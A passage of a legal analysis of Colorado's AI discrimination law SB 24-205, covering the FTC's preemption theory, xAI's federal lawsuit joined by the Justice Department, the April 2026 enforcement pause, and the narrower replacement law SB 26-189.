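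SB 24-205 did not require vendors to keep such changes secret. It pushed companies toward openness by requiring documents and a public statement from developers, though these may not have amounted to exactly the disclosure the FTC wants.

Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC has a better argument in obstacle preemption, which can apply even if a company could obey both federal and state law. The FTC could argue that Colorado makes hidden distortion more likely by pressuring developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. The firm also thinks it is unclear whether a company could simply announce that it designs its outputs to comply with discrimination law.

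This argument is hard to win. The commissioners relied on *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, in which the Supreme Court found that a federal natural gas law preempted a Michigan law. ICLE objects that the gas law set up a comprehensive federal scheme for its field, whereas state consumer protection laws have long operated alongside the FTC Act. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, would also have to defend obstacle preemption. Moriarty recalls that Ferguson called it "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

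### Objections from people who want preemption

ICLE favors uniform federal AI policy, but it told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that prevents companies from also complying with Section 5. It also argued that consumers could hardly expect perfect accuracy when companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warn them about errors. This second argument is weaker, because warning consumers about errors does not inform them that a company has deliberately steered the answers.

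Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had used Colorado as an example when he argued for the 2025 moratorium, objected too. In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree with the FTC that Colorado overstepped and that Congress should set a national framework, but they think the FTC is repeating Colorado's mistake. To enforce its policy, the agency would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matches what its model produces. They argue that this would violate the First Amendment and that future administrations would use the power against views they disliked.

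The Cato Institute makes a similar argument. After the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, the company released it again with filters that send some questions to less capable models. Cato argues that this could count as deception under the FTC's theory, since it steers users away from the answers they wanted. The example is a little unfair if Anthropic told users about the filters, but it shows that the government itself sometimes wants AI companies to put other goals ahead of the best possible answer.

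These objections carry more weight than those of the FTC's usual opponents, because Cato and R Street both dislike Colorado's approach and would benefit politically from a federal ruling against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, opposes the proposal on similar free-speech grounds and adds that the FTC lacks authority to preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone.

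Weiser and about 20 other attorneys general agreed with EFF on authority, writing that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted. They also used the FTC's argument about consumer expectations against it, since an employer that buys hiring software presumably expects it to comply with discrimination law. One company paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age, and few buyers would feel deceived if a vendor had removed that feature. The letter also cites a February 2026 settlement in which Trump's own Justice Department acted against a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded US workers.

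The comment period for the FTC's Federal Register notice closed on July 31, 2026, and the notice was still a proposal at the end of August. Even a final version would be guidance, and ICLE expects courts to give it little deference. A company that ignored Colorado's law because of the notice would be relying on a judge to accept a theory that no court has yet tested.

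## The lawsuit against the law and Colorado's decision to replace it

While the FTC was still working out its theory, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, almost twelve weeks before SB 24-205 was due to take effect. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Governor Polis signed a replacement for the law on May 14. No judge has ruled on whether the original was valid.

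### What xAI claimed

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims: two about free speech, two about interstate commerce, one about vagueness and one about equal protection. All of them concern developers' duties, since xAI said it was not a deployer. It did say that its chatbot, Grok, counted as a high-risk system because businesses used it to help make decisions in fields such as health care.

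The main free-speech claim is that building a chatbot involves editorial choices, such as which training data and standing instructions to give the model. xAI says that it designed Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking" and that the duty of reasonable care would force it to redesign Grok around Colorado's idea of fairness. Because the duty applied only to subjects such as jobs and loans, xAI calls it a content-based restriction on speech, which courts rarely uphold.

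Colorado could answer that it was regulating decisions about people, not opinions, because a score that keeps someone from getting a job is more like a rejection than an essay. xAI's examples of biased chatbots include Google's Gemini drawing popes of various ethnicities and several systems' answers about gun control. The law's duty of care would not have applied to either example.

xAI has a better point about general-purpose models. The same model may answer political questions and screen résumés, so retraining it for one task could change how it does the other. But xAI overstated this by claiming that "every technique" for meeting the duty alters the training data, the model's internal workings or its fine-tuning. In the same paragraph, it cites researchers who proposed changing the model's instructions instead, which a vendor could do for its hiring customers alone.

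The second free-speech claim, against the law's disclosure rules, was probably harder for Colorado to answer. States have more freedom to make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, but SB 24-205 required developers to describe how they managed the risk of "algorithmic discrimination", as the state defined it. xAI argued that few questions are more controversial than what counts as discrimination. But much of the required paperwork was factual, such as the summary of training data.

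xAI objected on interstate commerce grounds because the law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. If a Coloradan visited an out-of-state clinic that used Grok for a medical decision, xAI could be liable for something that happened entirely outside Colorado. The text does seem to allow this awkward result. But in a 2023 case about California's pork rules, the Supreme Court refused to strike down state laws merely because they affect business in other states. xAI relies on a footnote in that decision about out-of-state deals by people "with no connection to the State", yet it told the court that Grok has many registered users in Colorado.

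xAI also argued that the law's burden on commerce far outweighed any benefit, because existing statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same areas. This sits badly with its free-speech claim, which described similar statutes as aimed at intentional discrimination and attacked SB 24-205 for going further. If older laws already covered outcomes, a ban on "unlawful" impact added less than xAI feared.

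xAI's vagueness claim is stronger for some terms than for others. The company raised a fair question about whether "historical discrimination", a phrase in the diversity exemption, includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also called "reasonable care" uncertain, though courts have long applied that standard in negligence cases.

### Using Colorado's officials against the law

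xAI told the court that Polis and Weiser had "publicly (and repeatedly)" acknowledged that the law was fundamentally flawed. It had plenty to quote. Besides Polis's signing letter, there was a June 2024 statement in which Polis, Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the law's sponsor, promised to revise it. In May 2025, Polis and Weiser joined several other Colorado Democrats in asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. That August, Weiser called it "really problematic".

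These quotations show that the officials wanted a different law, but not that they thought this one was unconstitutional. xAI overstated the similarity when it said Weiser had objected for "substantially the same reasons" as the White House. In the remarks xAI quotes, he worried about innovation and businesses leaving Colorado. He did not suggest that the law would make AI systems give false answers, and he had promised to challenge Trump's executive order if the federal government withheld money from Colorado over the law.

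### The Justice Department's equal protection argument

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. The acting attorney general certified this case on April 24. That same day, Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the federal government's request to join, which Colorado did not oppose. The statute required him to grant it, so his decision does not show how he viewed the merits.

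The Department's complaint "focuses exclusively on the Equal Protection Clause", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge 2026* (2026) therefore wrongly reports that the Department argued federal policy preempts the law. xAI made no preemption claim either.

The Department's first argument is that a duty to prevent disparate impact pushes companies to use race and sex. According to its reasoning, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, companies had to look for gaps between groups, judge whether those gaps might be unlawful and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness". Since some gaps are inevitable, the Department predicted that companies would adjust their systems until the gaps disappeared and that "demographic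 calibration" would become the standard for compliance.

But a company that adjusted scores by race or sex would probably have violated SB 24-205 itself, and a company can measure results by sex without treating any applicant differently. The Department also objected to liability based on "statistics alone", but it overlooked the usual defense that a test is necessary for the job.

The argument still has some force because it can be hard to distinguish correcting a biased test from balancing its results. In 2009, Justice Antonin Scalia warned that disparate impact law and equal protection would eventually conflict. A court that fully accepted the Department's argument would also cast doubt on federal disparate impact rules, since the federal government must provide equal protection too.

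The second argument is that Colorado banned discrimination and then permitted it for the sake of diversity. xAI similarly claimed that it had to choose between keeping Grok neutral and building a system for the "sole purpose" of increasing diversity, which would be exempt from liability. That choice is unrealistic because a general-purpose chatbot cannot exist only to expand an applicant pool. The exemption also gave no protection from federal civil rights law.

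Even so, the exemption was probably easier to challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967) that a state can violate equal protection by encouraging private discrimination, and Colorado had excluded some differential treatment from its statute's definition of discrimination. A court that objected to the exemption might have struck down only that provision and kept the rest of the law.

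Trump had hedged his claim with "may", but in the Justice Department's press release (2026), Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate referred without that qualification to laws "like Colorado's that force AI models to produce false results".

### What the April 27 order did

A court paused enforcement of SB 24-205, but reports that it struck the law down are wrong. xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser's office jointly requested the pause on the day the Department joined the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27 in a short order reproduced by the Clearinghouse. He reasoned that a pause would save the parties money and serve the public interest, and he did not discuss whether the law was constitutional.

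Chung ordered Weiser not to begin investigations or other enforcement over violations of SB 24-205 or of any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which xAI has yet to request. xAI must make that request, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for whichever law applies. Chung did not specify what happens if xAI files nothing.

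The order does not limit the pause to xAI, so it seems to protect every company. Weiser also could not penalize earlier violations once the pause ended. But the order binds only the attorney general, so a rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

The docket, as updated on November 16, 2026, listed no injunction request. Its latest entry was a lawyer's withdrawal on October 2.

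Weiser's office published a first draft of Colorado's rules on August 11. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, says the draft set detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review. A revised draft followed on October 6 and a public hearing on October 26. The office has to adopt the required rules by January 1, 2027, the day the new law takes effect. If it adopted them on December 31, xAI's request would be due on January 28, and the pause would continue for at least several weeks after the law took effect.

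Business groups nonetheless asked for more time. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that companies needed at least twelve months after the final rules. The state had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that such a promise is not binding. The court's order binds the attorney general, though nobody knows how long it will last. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules.

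### What the new law kept and dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1. Rodriguez sponsored it, as he had the 2024 law, and several Republicans joined him.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Dropped |
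| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Principal reasons, the system's contribution, and data types and sources | The system's role within 30 days; data types and sources on request |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
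| Chance to fix a violation | A defense for companies that found and fixed it themselves | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

The biggest loss for a rejected job applicant may be the right to be told the principal reasons for the rejection. The employer must now describe the decision and the software's part in it, which might mean saying little more than that a program ranked the applicants. The attorney general's rules could require more detail.

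Developers still have to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, but they no longer have to explain how they tested it for discrimination. The new law also excludes tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review, which addresses one of xAI's complaints. Consumer chatbots are exempt if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms forbid such use. The consumer version of Grok may qualify because its terms already ban "high-stakes automated decisions", though xAI's business terms contain no express ban.

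The new law is tougher on developers in one respect. If an employer's use of AI breaks Colorado's existing discrimination laws, a court must divide responsibility between the employer and the developer according to their fault. A contract that shifts either company's share to the other is generally void. The developer is responsible only if the employer used the system as intended.

These changes remove the duty of care and the diversity exemption, which were most of what the Justice Department attacked. The Department could still object to disparate impact under Colorado's older discrimination laws, but it would then be challenging ordinary civil rights law. xAI's claims about disclosure and interstate commerce would apply more easily to the new law.

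The start date caused some confusion. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) reported on June 8 that the country's first real AI enforcement deadline was 22 days away, although Polis had already signed the replacement and the court had paused enforcement. The drafting added to the confusion because most of SB 26-189, including the repeal, takes effect on January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the old duties could have applied from June 30. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented", and Weiser could not have enforced it anyway because of the pause.

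### Did federal pressure cause the rewrite?

Colorado's politicians had wanted to change the law since the day Polis signed it, and they tried and failed twice in 2025. According to xAI, the bill introduced that August would have replaced most of the law with lighter transparency rules, but legislators reduced it to a delay. Polis convened a working group in October, two months before Trump's executive order.

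On March 17, 2026, 23 days before xAI sued, the Colorado AI Policy Work Group published *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, a proposal to repeal and reenact the 2024 law. SB 26-189 later carried almost exactly the same title. xAI told the court that the proposal would remove the duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination and narrow developers' disclosures. The lawsuit therefore cannot have produced the main idea of the rewrite. Polis and Weiser had also requested the new start date, January 2027, in May 2025.

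The timing of events in the final weeks is better evidence of federal influence. No legislator had introduced the proposal when xAI sued, and Rocky Mountain Voice reported in late April that it still had no bill number with sixteen days left in the session. Yet it passed by huge margins, after similar talks had collapsed the previous summer. The lawsuit may have persuaded the law's defenders that they could lose everything in court, and Trump's threat to withhold federal money may have given industry more leverage earlier in the talks.

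But the legislature also had its own deadline, because the 2024 law was due to take effect on June 30. Rodriguez had sounded open to the proposal before the lawsuit, telling Axios Denver in March that its drafters were "attempting to keep the important parts of the policy". The April 27 order made the deadline somewhat less urgent, since Weiser could not enforce the old law even if the legislature did nothing. Federal pressure may well have helped the bill pass in time, but Colorado would probably have narrowed the law without it.

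### How each side described the change

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the new act as a replacement that reenacts the old provisions "with new requirements". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) similarly says that the state has shifted its attention from the technology to "real-world outcomes". That is true of the rules on liability for discrimination, but the state also dropped the assessments that would have made companies look for bad outcomes in advance. Zweifel-Keegan more accurately describes the law as "narrower than its predecessor".

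The FTC's commissioners were still unsatisfied in July. By mid-November, xAI and the Justice Department had not told the court their views on the new version, and both of their complaints still challenged SB 24-205.
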